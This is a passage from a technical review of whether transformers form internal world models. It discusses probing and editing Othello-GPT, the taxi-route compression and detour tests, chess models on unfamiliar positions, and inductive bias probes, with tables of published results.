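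Beckmann and Queloz also say that a representation must help explain successful performance. The bridge experiment doesn't meet this standard. It forces the feature to a value it never normally reaches, and the model then makes a false statement. This shows that the feature affects the output, but not that it helps the model give correct answers about the bridge.

Williams applies his second question to Chen and colleagues' experiment on cities and makes two criticisms. The first is that they scored the answers against true geography, although they used models trained only to predict text. Such a model succeeds when it gives the likely continuation. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków tomorrow and people went on writing "Warsaw", then "Warsaw" would still be the right prediction even though it was false. This probably makes little difference to Chen and colleagues' main result. The true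 country of a city is usually also the most likely next word, so an accuracy near zero would be a failure by either standard.

His second criticism is more damaging. The patterns in how place names occur together in text resemble geography, so an internal structure that matches the map will also match those patterns. Chen and colleagues varied only the match with the map, so their edits might have worked by disturbing the model's record of word statistics, not by changing how well the structure matched the map.

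Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the real relationships or the word statistics more closely, to see which adjustment improves performance more. The test requires cases where the relationships and the statistics differ. For example, text may link Australia more strongly with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more strongly with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. For a model trained further on human ratings of its answers, he would count true answers, rather than likely ones, as successes.

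Both criticisms mostly do not apply to Othello. In random games, the possible next moves are exactly the legal ones, so predicting well is the same as applying the rules correctly. The edits also make the represented board conflict with the statistics of the transcript. After f5 and d6, no training game continues with d3, because the move is illegal, but d3 becomes a correct prediction once the edit turns d5 black. A model that relied only on which moves follow which would have no basis for predicting it.

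## Tests with different routes to the same state and with forced detours

Vafa and colleagues designed tests of whether a model works out a usable state by itself, rather than using one that researchers have edited. The tests compare the model's continuations after different histories and force it off the route it was generating. They use only the model's outputs, so they measure behaviour independently of probes, and their results can be compared with probe scores.

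### Why a legal next move shows so little

The tests apply to any domain that is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning it has a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Some tokens are invalid in some states. For taxi routes, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and most tokens are compass directions.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the whole automaton if it always identifies the set of valid next tokens exactly. They also use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can predict next tokens nearly perfectly without coming close to recovering the automaton.

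In a variant of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. A model that gives every column a probability of one in seven, whatever the players have done, has no information about the board. Yet on a grid with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. Only longer sequences would reveal the problem, because they eventually fill a column and the model would still give that column a probability of one in seven.

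### Compression and distinction

Sequence compression uses two histories that lead to the same state. In the column game, playing 1 and then 2 leads to the same state as playing 2 and then 1, so the same continuations should be valid after both. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history, then check that the model gives every token in them a probability above 1% after the other. The pair fails if any token falls below this threshold.

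Sequence distinction uses histories that lead to different states. Suppose column 1 has room for one more disc on one board and for two on another. Playing 1 twice is then legal only on the second board. The researchers look for the shortest sequences that separate two states in this way, and report two scores:

- Recall is the share of the true separating sequences that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other.
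- Precision is the share of the sequences separated by the model that really are valid from one state and invalid from the other.

The model that guesses uniformly never treats two boards differently, so it has a recall of 0 but would get a perfect compression score. A model therefore has to do well on both tests.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three sets of routes. The first contains the shortest path for each of 2.9 million real taxi trips. The second has 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which the researchers made by adding simulated traffic to the streets. The third has 91 million random walks. The model in the opening example, whose routes failed after detours, learned from the first set.

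| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models score very well on the first two measures. The probe on an untrained transformer scores only 0.10, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes are the shortest. But the two models trained on purposeful routes fail most of the compression and distinction tests. Even the random-walk model fails half of the compression tests, although it passes all of them when the researchers compare only the next move.

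All three models also took the detour test from the opening example, with randomly chosen legal moves as the detours. The table gives the share of valid routes at each detour rate.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

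Forcing the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, instead of a random legal move, made little difference except at the highest detour rate, where the random-walk model's score fell to 0.51.

In the 1% column, about a third of the shortest-path model's routes failed. Its routes average just under 40 moves, so only about a third of them would include a detour. This suggests that a single detour is usually enough to ruin a route.

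However, the comparison somewhat favours the random-walk model. Random walks consist largely of turns that a driver heading for a destination would not take, so routes with occasional random detours resemble that model's training data but not the other two models'. The random-walk model's near-perfect score with 10% detours is therefore weak evidence that it generalises.

### The reconstructed street map

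Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, to show what the errors mean. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and had the model produce a route for each. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds a real street for every legal step. When a step is illegal, it adds a made-up street in that direction, ending wherever allows the most later steps. It limits how long the streets can be and how many can meet at one intersection.

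The map from the random-walk model has streets that run in a different direction from their labels and flyovers that cross other streets. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed one direction in some of them to match the model's error rate. The map from these corrupted routes looked much closer to the real Manhattan. They conclude that the model's errors are not just occasional mistakes in using a correct map.

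But this control doesn't cover every kind of error. A model with a perfect map might mistake its location and give directions that are legal somewhere else, which the algorithm would turn into false streets. The control instead changes a direction at random, and the rest of the route still follows from the true location.

### Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained and probed. The version trained on championship games failed, while the version trained on synthetic games almost always passed.

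| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, no detours | 1% random detours | 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When half of the synthetic model's moves were replaced, 99% of its games were still valid. But it had trained on random legal moves, so the random detours resembled its training data.

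Li and colleagues had already found clear differences between the two models in both probe errors and illegal moves, so the researchers' claim that earlier measures made the models look similar is hard to accept. The championship model made illegal moves 5.17% of the time. If these errors were independent, it would complete a 60-move game without one only about 4% of the time.

Its perfect score without detours is therefore surprising, but it may come from a single game, since a model that always plays its top move from the same opening position plays the same game every time. The existing measures did contain a warning, but it was easy to miss because a 5% error rate sounds small.

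### Logic puzzles, as of 2024

The third application used general-purpose language models and puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. The researchers gave a model two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible, then asked whether each of five further statements was consistent with each set. A model failed if any of its answers differed between the two sets.

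The eight models, which included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, solved between 77% and 100% of puzzles whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and their distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The strict scoring explains some of this gap. If the five answers were independent, a model that was inconsistent on about a quarter of the statements would get GPT-4's score.

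Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the 2024 scores don't show how well current systems perform. The researchers also did not probe these models, so the puzzle results can't show whether decoding is linked to behaviour.

### A correct map and a mistaken location

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed the conclusion about the taxi map after examining the released random-walk model's activations. They averaged the activations at each intersection, then identified the model's location by finding the average closest to its current activations. On rides not used to compute the averages, this simple method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

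They also found evidence that the model represents the streets. A probe could usually predict from the model's activations which intersection each legal move would lead to. It was right 89.2% of the time when the model was at intersections left out of the probe's training.

To test whether the model uses its represented location, the researchers edited that representation. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When they changed the represented location from one to the other, the model chose the right move for the new location in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when they added the vector for a random intersection instead.

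They argue that the problem arises because the model stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model favours moves that are legal at that other intersection. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations.

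Most of the failures came from situations that were almost absent from training. The random walks usually started near their destinations, a median of 9 moves away, compared with 32 in the routes for the reconstructed map. States in which the model had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these longer ones. They accounted for 57% of the rides that left the real streets.

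These results offer a rare case-by-case link between decoding and behaviour. On the longer rides, the decoded location was wrong at only 1.5% of steps, but Beckmann and colleagues' breakdown of the illegal moves implies that the model made at least 53% of them when the decoded location was wrong. A wrong reading is therefore a useful warning sign, although most wrong readings were harmless. Checking for wrong readings would still miss many errors, because in another 24% of illegal moves the correct intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from other intersections led to the error.

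If mistaken locations cause the failures, correcting them should help. The researchers added the vector for the true intersection after every move, with these results:

| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The correction prevented about two-thirds of the departures from real streets but only about a quarter of the failures after detours. Either the correction was incomplete, or something besides a mistaken location contributes to those failures.

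They also question what the compression score measures. In 146 pairs of histories, the decoded location was correct at the end of both, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept pairs of histories fixed and moved only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the decoded location was correct after both histories in 99.8% of cases. The model represented both histories as ending in the same place, but the test also requires it to complete a long ride afterwards.

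The compression score also depends on the probability threshold. Vafa and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller sample, while distinction stayed at 0.97 or above. A low compression score is a behavioural failure under their definition, which requires the right continuations at any length. But it doesn't show that the model confuses two histories at the point where they meet.

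The method worked for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model, but for only 12.7% in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version. The model in the opening example may therefore never have formed a reliable map, even though an ordinary probe could identify its position 91% of the time.

### Do better probe scores identify the more robust model?

In both taxi routes and Othello, the model that performed best with detours also had the best probe score. But both shortest-path models and the championship Othello model collapsed despite probe scores above 90%. The two rankings also did not always match, since the noisy shortest-path model had a slightly better probe score than the shortest-path model but did worse with 1% random detours.

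The pattern also rests on only three taxi models and two Othello models. In each domain, the robust model had trained on random sequences, and on far more sequences than the other models. Random data covers more states, which could separately improve the probe score and the response to detours. Researchers need to compare models trained on the same data to tell whether the probe score helps predict robustness beyond what the training data explains.

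*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares five models trained on the same shortest-path routes. One learned to predict only the next token, one the next four, and one the next eight. The other two were also penalised when their predictions departed from the activations the model later computed.

| Training method | Location probe | Compression | Valid routes with 1% detours |
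|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.926 | 0.108 | 0.692 |
| Four tokens | 0.964 | 0.119 | 0.708 |
| Eight tokens | 0.964 | 0.114 | 0.716 |
| Four tokens, with penalty | 0.943 | 0.135 | 0.727 |
| Eight tokens, with penalty | 0.967 | 0.143 | 0.733 |

The models with the lowest and highest probe scores are also the least and most robust, but the model with the second-lowest probe score is the second most robust. Compression matches the robustness ranking more closely. Each detour score has a standard error of about 0.015, so even the gap between the most and least robust models is only about twice its own standard error, and the other differences could easily be chance. A four-point improvement in probe score went with, at best, a slightly smaller collapse in performance under detours.

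A higher compression score doesn't reliably identify the more robust model either. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% random detours, ordinary training gave 85% valid routes and a compression score of 0.65. Also training the network to predict its own next activations gave 95% valid routes and a score of 0.71. But a method that predicted several future tokens jointly gave 87% valid routes, slightly more than ordinary training, with a compression score of 0.32.

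Beckmann and colleagues propose their own method of reading the location as a better indicator. They applied it to the three original taxi models and two of the narrower ones, all with adversarial detours at a rate of 75%.

| Model | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Successful rides with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 0.2% |
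| Random walks, original | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, narrower | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, narrower, trained to predict activations | 99.9% | 78.5% |

This indicator would have given a clear warning about the first two models. It is stricter than an ordinary probe partly because it fits no weights that could detect a faint signal. In a separate check on the shortest-path model, a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, while the simple averages were right only 53.9% of the time. The indicator also scores each intersection separately, so good results on busy streets can't hide poor ones elsewhere.

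But the researchers chose the indicator after they knew which models were fragile, and the large gap is again between models trained on random routes and models trained on purposeful ones. Among the random-walk models, the indicator is too close to its maximum to usefully predict the difference between 63% and 78%. The editing test ranks those three models in the opposite order.

A single training run shows the same limit. Early on, the indicator and the success rate on rides with detours rose together. Between steps 45,000 and 300,000, the indicator rose only from 97.6% to 99.6%, while the success rate rose from 59.5% to 77.0%. A very low indicator was therefore a good sign of fragility, but the success rate could still improve a lot after the indicator was already very high.

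### Chess models with almost perfect boards

Balogh and Jelasity deliberately raised the probe score. They trained chess models in the ordinary way, then trained matching models to make the board readable by a linear probe while learning to predict moves. Each model played 1,000 games as Black against an opponent that chose random legal moves. Each game began with ten moves taken from the model's training games. The table gives the share of games in which the model attempted an illegal move.

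| Training games | Probe accuracy, ordinary | Probe accuracy, joint | Illegal move, ordinary | Illegal move, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 98.3% | 61% | 61% |
| 2 million random | 91.8% | 100.0% | 30% | 31% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 100.0% | 9% | 11% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1% | 98.8% | 72% | 77% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 96.4% | 100.0% | 12% | 15% |
| 16 million by people online | 97.0% | 100.0% | 5% | 3% |

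Across the six ordinary models, the probe score predicts robustness quite well. The rankings by probe score and by robustness have a correlation of 0.89 and differ only in the order of neighbouring models.

The joint models show why this ranking can mislead. Their decoded boards are almost perfect, yet they attempted illegal moves about as often as the ordinary models. The probe score and robustness had risen together because larger datasets improved both, but raising the probe score directly did not improve robustness. Balogh and Jelasity found that the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe were almost perpendicular to those that would most improve the move predictions. The joint models seem to have stored the board in a part of their activations that the move prediction hardly used.

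The table also casts some doubt on the idea that random training data produces more robust models. The model trained on 16 million games between people made fewer illegal moves than any model trained on random games. But its games against the random opponent were about half as long as those of the model trained on 10 million random games, so it had fewer chances to make an illegal move. Still, a model trained on purposeful play evidently doesn't have to do as badly as the championship Othello model, which had far fewer games to learn from.

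Random moves are also a fairly easy test. Balogh and Jelasity built a harder opponent that looks one move ahead and picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against this opponent, the share of games with an illegal move rose from 9% to 45% for the ordinary model trained on 10 million random games, and from 11% to 45% for its joint counterpart, from which a probe could read the board almost perfectly.

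## Tests on unfamiliar positions and changed rules

Forced detours change the moves that lead to a position, but the position may still resemble those in the training data. Other tests make positions unfamiliar by leaving some kinds out of training, shuffling the pieces or changing the rules.

### A missing opening

The mildest of these tests uses Othello, where Black has four possible first moves. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, leaving out the quarter of all possible games that open with C5 in their labelling of the board. The model's top move was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on all four openings. If a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and all the extra errors fell in those games, the error rate in them would still be only about 0.05%.

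However, only the start of the transcript is new to the model in the missing games. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, other move orders can lead to the same boards. In standard notation, for example, the moves f5, f6, e6 lead to the same position as e6, f6, f5, so leaving out every game that opens with f5 would not remove that position from the training data. Players can also place a disc on the missing square later in the game.

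### Chess positions left out of training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 528 million positions from online chess games, each labelled with the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranked highest. They first removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece. In some of these, White had three queens, or one player had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

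They then tested the network on the missing kinds of position and on some stranger ones. For the shuffled starts, they rearranged the pieces behind the pawns. The popular variant Chess960 uses 960 of these arrangements. The last set gave White two to four rooks and up to 15 knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches the engine's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
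| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Any shuffled start | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network followed the rules much more reliably than it found good moves. The best-move figures for puzzles and starting positions aren't fully comparable, because a puzzle usually has one clearly best move and a starting position has several good ones. But on the boards crowded with knights, the network's choice was among the engine's ten best moves only 13.8% of the time.

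The legal-move rates for shuffled starts are less impressive than they look. The pawns stand on their usual squares, so moving the king's pawn two squares is always legal. A network that always played that move would score 100%, which is higher than this network's score.

The puzzles are better evidence that the network has learned the rules. Its only illegal moves there involved pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their king from attack. It moved one illegally in four of the 342 puzzles that had them.

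These tests cover only part of what Othello-GPT does, because the tested network receives each position as text listing what stands on every square and never has to work out the board from a list of moves. Like the edited Othello boards that no game could reach, they measure how well a network uses an unusual position it is given. Mészáros and colleagues did not run a probe, and finding the board in the activations would have meant little because the input already contained it.

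### Chess960 and Horde

The same network also played whole games under standard rules, in Chess960 and in Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played on the website Lichess, mostly against whoever chose to play it, and in tournaments against an engine at five weakened settings.

| Game | Legal moves in tournaments | Lichess rating | Place among six players |
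|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.92% | 1550 | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 1571 | 5th |
| Horde | 95.96% | 1178 | 6th |

In Horde, the network won 45 of 250 games as Black, playing for a goal it had never trained on, and 31 of 250 as White, playing with an army it had never seen. But with a legal-move rate of 96%, it would get through 30 moves without an illegal one only 29% of the time if errors were independent.

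The Chess960 results depend on the opponent. The network dropped two places against the engine, but its rating against people on Lichess hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the engine searches for good moves in the same way from any starting position, while people rely on openings they have memorised. If so, the network did play worse in Chess960, but its Lichess rating held steady because its human opponents played worse too.

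Small networks can fail to give even legal moves in unfamiliar positions. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained networks with 25 million parameters on chess positions and their best moves, then tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate. A network trained on other puzzles gave a legal move 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for one trained on positions from engine games. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of position in the training data, but the puzzle-trained network was also trained on 244 times as many positions, which could explain much of the gap.

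### Imitating weak players

Karvonen's chess models have to work out the board from the moves, and their win rates fell sharply when games began with 20 random moves. Random openings can leave either side ahead by luck, but that would tend to pull a win rate towards 50%, so it probably doesn't explain a fall to far below 50%.

To test his explanation that the models were imitating weak players, Karvonen averaged a model's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. He used the difference between the two averages as a skill direction, which he added to or subtracted from the activations during play. The table gives win rates against Stockfish's weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win.

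| Model and start | No edit | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The edit restored about half of the performance each model had lost after random openings, but made little difference after standard ones. It used the same direction in every game, so it couldn't have supplied information about where the pieces were. The models must already have had enough information about the board to play considerably better than they did.

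The cause of the remaining loss is unclear. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same experiments, Karvonen writes that the models may struggle to generalise to such games, or that a less crude edit might recover more of their ability. His board probe results can't distinguish between these explanations because he tested the probe only on ordinary games.

Illegal moves would be more informative than win rates. A model that only imitates weak players should play badly but legally, because their games still consist of legal moves. A model that has lost track of the pieces should also make illegal moves.

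### Illegal moves after random openings

Balogh and Jelasity ran this kind of test on their ordinary and joint models trained on the same collection of Lichess games. Each model played 1,000 games from every type of opening, against both the random opponent and the harder one. The table gives the share of games in which the model made an illegal move.

| Opening | Random opponent, ordinary | Random opponent, joint | Harder opponent, ordinary | Harder opponent, joint |
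|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar moves | 11% | 8% | about 39% | about 35% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 22% | 67% | 66% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 27% | 79% | 74% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 34% | 86% | 80% |

These figures include illegal moves made after move 150, the length limit for games in the training data. Many of the models became unreliable beyond that point.

Imitation of weak play can't easily explain the rise in illegal moves, so at least some of the failure must come from errors in tracking the board or in using that information. This conclusion may not apply to Karvonen's models, which differ in size and in the notation they learned.

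The joint model's results also complicate the earlier finding that a more readable board brought no benefit. After 60 random moves, it made an illegal move against the random opponent in 34% of games, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. Each model played 1,000 games, so chance differences between games are unlikely to explain the gap. But there was only one model of each type, and retraining them might give a different result. The advantage was also much smaller against the harder opponent.

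*Chess-World-Model* measures tracking more directly, by training networks to output the full position after every move. The largest networks got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions completely right in games between people, and 96.6% to 99.0% in random games of the same length. Unfamiliar moves therefore made tracking harder even for networks trained specifically to do it.

Scores fell much further on full-length random games. The best network got about 80% of positions right, and one that had scored 98.7% on the shorter random games got only 61%. Some of these errors may be only in the move counters, which a correct answer also had to include and which reach unusually high values in long games.

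### General-purpose language models

General-purpose models show a similar decline when the position is unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 500 positions of each of three kinds and asked for the best move. Some positions came from well-known openings and some from 20 random moves. For the rest, the researchers scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. At their lowest reasoning settings, two of the models gave these shares of illegal moves:

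| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. However, they also counted answers that couldn't be read as a chess move as illegal. Their totals imply that these made up at least a third of Claude's illegal answers on the scattered boards.

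GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves on the scattered boards when it reasoned more. At least 70% of its moves were illegal with minimal reasoning, compared with at most 30% with moderate reasoning. The 30% limit follows from the average loss of 299 points, because the researchers scored each illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The model used about 17,000 tokens for each of these positions, compared with 3,400 for a known opening. A probe applied before the model starts to reason would miss anything the model works out while reasoning.

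As with Mészáros and colleagues' network, the models received the position as text and didn't have to track it. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined chess commentary by somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. These models rarely put pieces on the wrong squares or misjudged which moves were legal in the current position. But the lines of future moves they described without software often became inconsistent after several moves. Tools for checking legality and looking up the board removed most such errors and left mainly tactical ones.

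A model can give an illegal answer even when it represents the board correctly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) supplied both the current board and a list of legal moves, but failures to follow the instructions still ended 71.9% of games for models without reasoning and 24.4% for reasoning models. *ChessQA* (2025) also found cases in which a model analysed a position soundly and then gave the wrong final answer.

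Another way to make a chess position unfamiliar is to rotate it by 180 degrees, which doesn't change its value if there are no pawns or castling rights. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 positions in both orientations. Each model's two scores were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often labelled the rotated positions illegal. Their evaluations evidently depended on which squares the pieces occupied as well as on the pieces' positions relative to one another.

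Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the error rates are out of date as a description of current systems.

### Probing and playing on the same positions

Few of these studies measure both the decoded board and the model's behaviour on the same unfamiliar positions. Beckmann and colleagues did this for taxi routes by comparing the decoded location with illegal moves on unusually long rides. The closest equivalent in chess is a test against another of Balogh and Jelasity's opponents, which chooses the legal move that maximises the probe's error in decoding the board.

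Against the ordinary models trained on random games, this opponent provoked illegal moves in fewer games than the opponent that played at random, although it should have been very effective if the models chose their moves from the decoded board. When a model made an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. Only 19% of the ordinary Lichess model's illegal moves, and 14% of those made by the model trained on 10 million random games, were legal on the decoded board.

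So a misread board doesn't explain the error in most of these cases. The probe might still help catch illegal moves, because software could check each move against the decoded board before playing it. Its usefulness would depend on how often the check also flagged legal moves.

*From States to Dynamics* tests a way to warn of illegal moves without decoding the board. The method measures how much Othello-GPT's activations change from one move to the next and looks for a shift in the size of those changes. When one illegal and one legal move were picked at random, it scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

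A fuller experiment would fit a board probe on ordinary games and then run the model on unfamiliar ones. For each position, researchers would record whether the model's move was legal and whether the probe was right about the squares that determine its legality. They would also need to fit a second probe on some of the unfamiliar games, in case the first failed only because the model encodes the board differently in those games. Unfamiliar positions can have many more or fewer legal moves than ordinary ones, which changes the chance that a random move is legal. *MetaOthello* (2026), which probes transformers trained on variants of Othello, accounts for this by scoring predictions relative to random guessing.

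Karvonen's random openings would be a good first test, since he has released his models, data and code. If a probe could still read almost every board correctly in those games, and the moves remained legal, his explanation that the models imitate weak players would look much stronger. If neither probe could read the boards, the models were probably no longer representing where the pieces were.

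## Adapting trained models to new tasks about the same world

Besides testing a model's original task on unfamiliar positions, researchers can keep the inputs familiar and change the task. For example, they could take a model that predicts Othello moves and briefly train it to predict which player has more discs. If the model already computes the board, it only has to learn to compare two totals, and a small number of examples should be enough. A model that finds legal moves in some other way would have much more to learn.

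Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test they call an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to infer from a small amount of new data. Despite the name "probe", the test uses only the answers a model gives after some further training (fine-tuning), not its activations.

### A hundred random labels

For Othello, the test has four steps:

1. Give each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all move orders leading to the same position share a label.
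2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples.
3. Have the copy label 2,000 move sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, for 100 copies in all.

The random labels give no basis for calling a copy's answer about a new position right or wrong, so the test checks consistency instead. Let *m*(*x*) be the label that a copy gives to move sequence *x*. The two scores, averaged over pairs of sequences and over copies, are

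respecting = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | same board)

distinguishing = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | different boards)

Vafa and colleagues rescale the respecting and distinguishing scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. A copy that always answers 0 scores 1 for respecting and 0 for distinguishing, while one that answers at random scores about 0 for respecting and 1 for distinguishing. Neither copy's answers depend on the board, and each copy's scores add up to about 1. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is therefore a rough measure of how much the labels depend on the board.

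They tested five kinds of network trained on 20 million games: a transformer, two older recurrent designs (an RNN and an LSTM) and two newer alternatives to the transformer (Mamba and Mamba-2). Each network's top move was legal at least 99.2% of the time, and the transformer's 99.9%. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks of the same designs from random weights. The last column is calculated from their scores.

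| Network | Respecting, untrained → pretrained | Distinguishing, untrained → pretrained | Sum above 1, untrained → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 0.22 → 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 0.12 → 0.17 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 0.55 → 0.33 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 0.23 → 0.41 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 0.36 → 0.35 |

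Pretraining on Othello made the transformer no more likely to label identical boards the same way, but much more likely to give different boards the same label. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models don't rely on the board when they learn a new task. This conclusion fits the transformer well, but the labels of the RNN and Mamba followed the board more closely after pretraining.

### Why an untrained network scores so well

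A transformer with random weights scores better than one that plays almost perfectly, probably because the transcripts being compared are so similar. Two Othello games can reach the same board only if the players have used the same squares, so their transcripts contain the same moves in a different order. Even a random network may respond to them similarly. The untrained result therefore shows roughly what score surface similarity alone can produce.

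Vafa and colleagues also used a much simpler world, in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions. Two sequences that end in the same position may have little else in common. The sum of the untrained transformer's scores exceeded 1 by only 0.01, and pretraining raised this excess to 0.16. For the LSTM, the excess rose from 0.17 to 0.70. The test can therefore detect a state that a network has learned, at least in a small world.

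They tried to remove the shortcut from the Othello test by choosing 210 ten-move openings that all use the same squares and end in the same board. The test sequences are these openings and their shorter beginnings. But about nine in ten pairs of sequences differ in length, so their boards hold different numbers of discs. A network that tracked only which squares were occupied, and ignored flips, could treat all sequences that reach the same board alike and still distinguish most pairs that reach different boards.

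A failure to track flips therefore doesn't easily explain the transformer's low scores. Occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute, and Othello-GPT already encodes it in its first layer. The pretrained transformer almost certainly encodes it too, but its fine-tuned copies don't consistently base their labels on it.

### The representation or the training procedure

Random labels are unusual to learn because two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to have different labels as the same label. A network that encodes the board as Othello-GPT does, with a direction for each square, will have similar activations for those two boards, and fine-tuning will tend to give them the same label. Even a perfect board representation could therefore score badly on distinguishing. Respecting is a fairer score, because a network that worked only from the board would always give the same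 board the same label.

The activations also contain other information, such as which square the last player chose. With only 100 examples, fine-tuning may pick up on that instead of the board. The result depends on how the network learns as well as on what it represents, and the amount of data makes a large difference:

| Examples per copy | Respecting, pretrained transformer | Distinguishing, pretrained transformer |
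|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

The number of fine-tuning steps mattered much less. To find out how much of the shortfall comes from the procedure, researchers could give a network the actual board as input and fine-tune it on the same random labels.

Vafa and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They define a model as a learning algorithm because people adapt general-purpose models to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues want to know what such a model learns from limited data. Their scores are relevant to that question, but a low score doesn't show that the activations lack a representation of the board.

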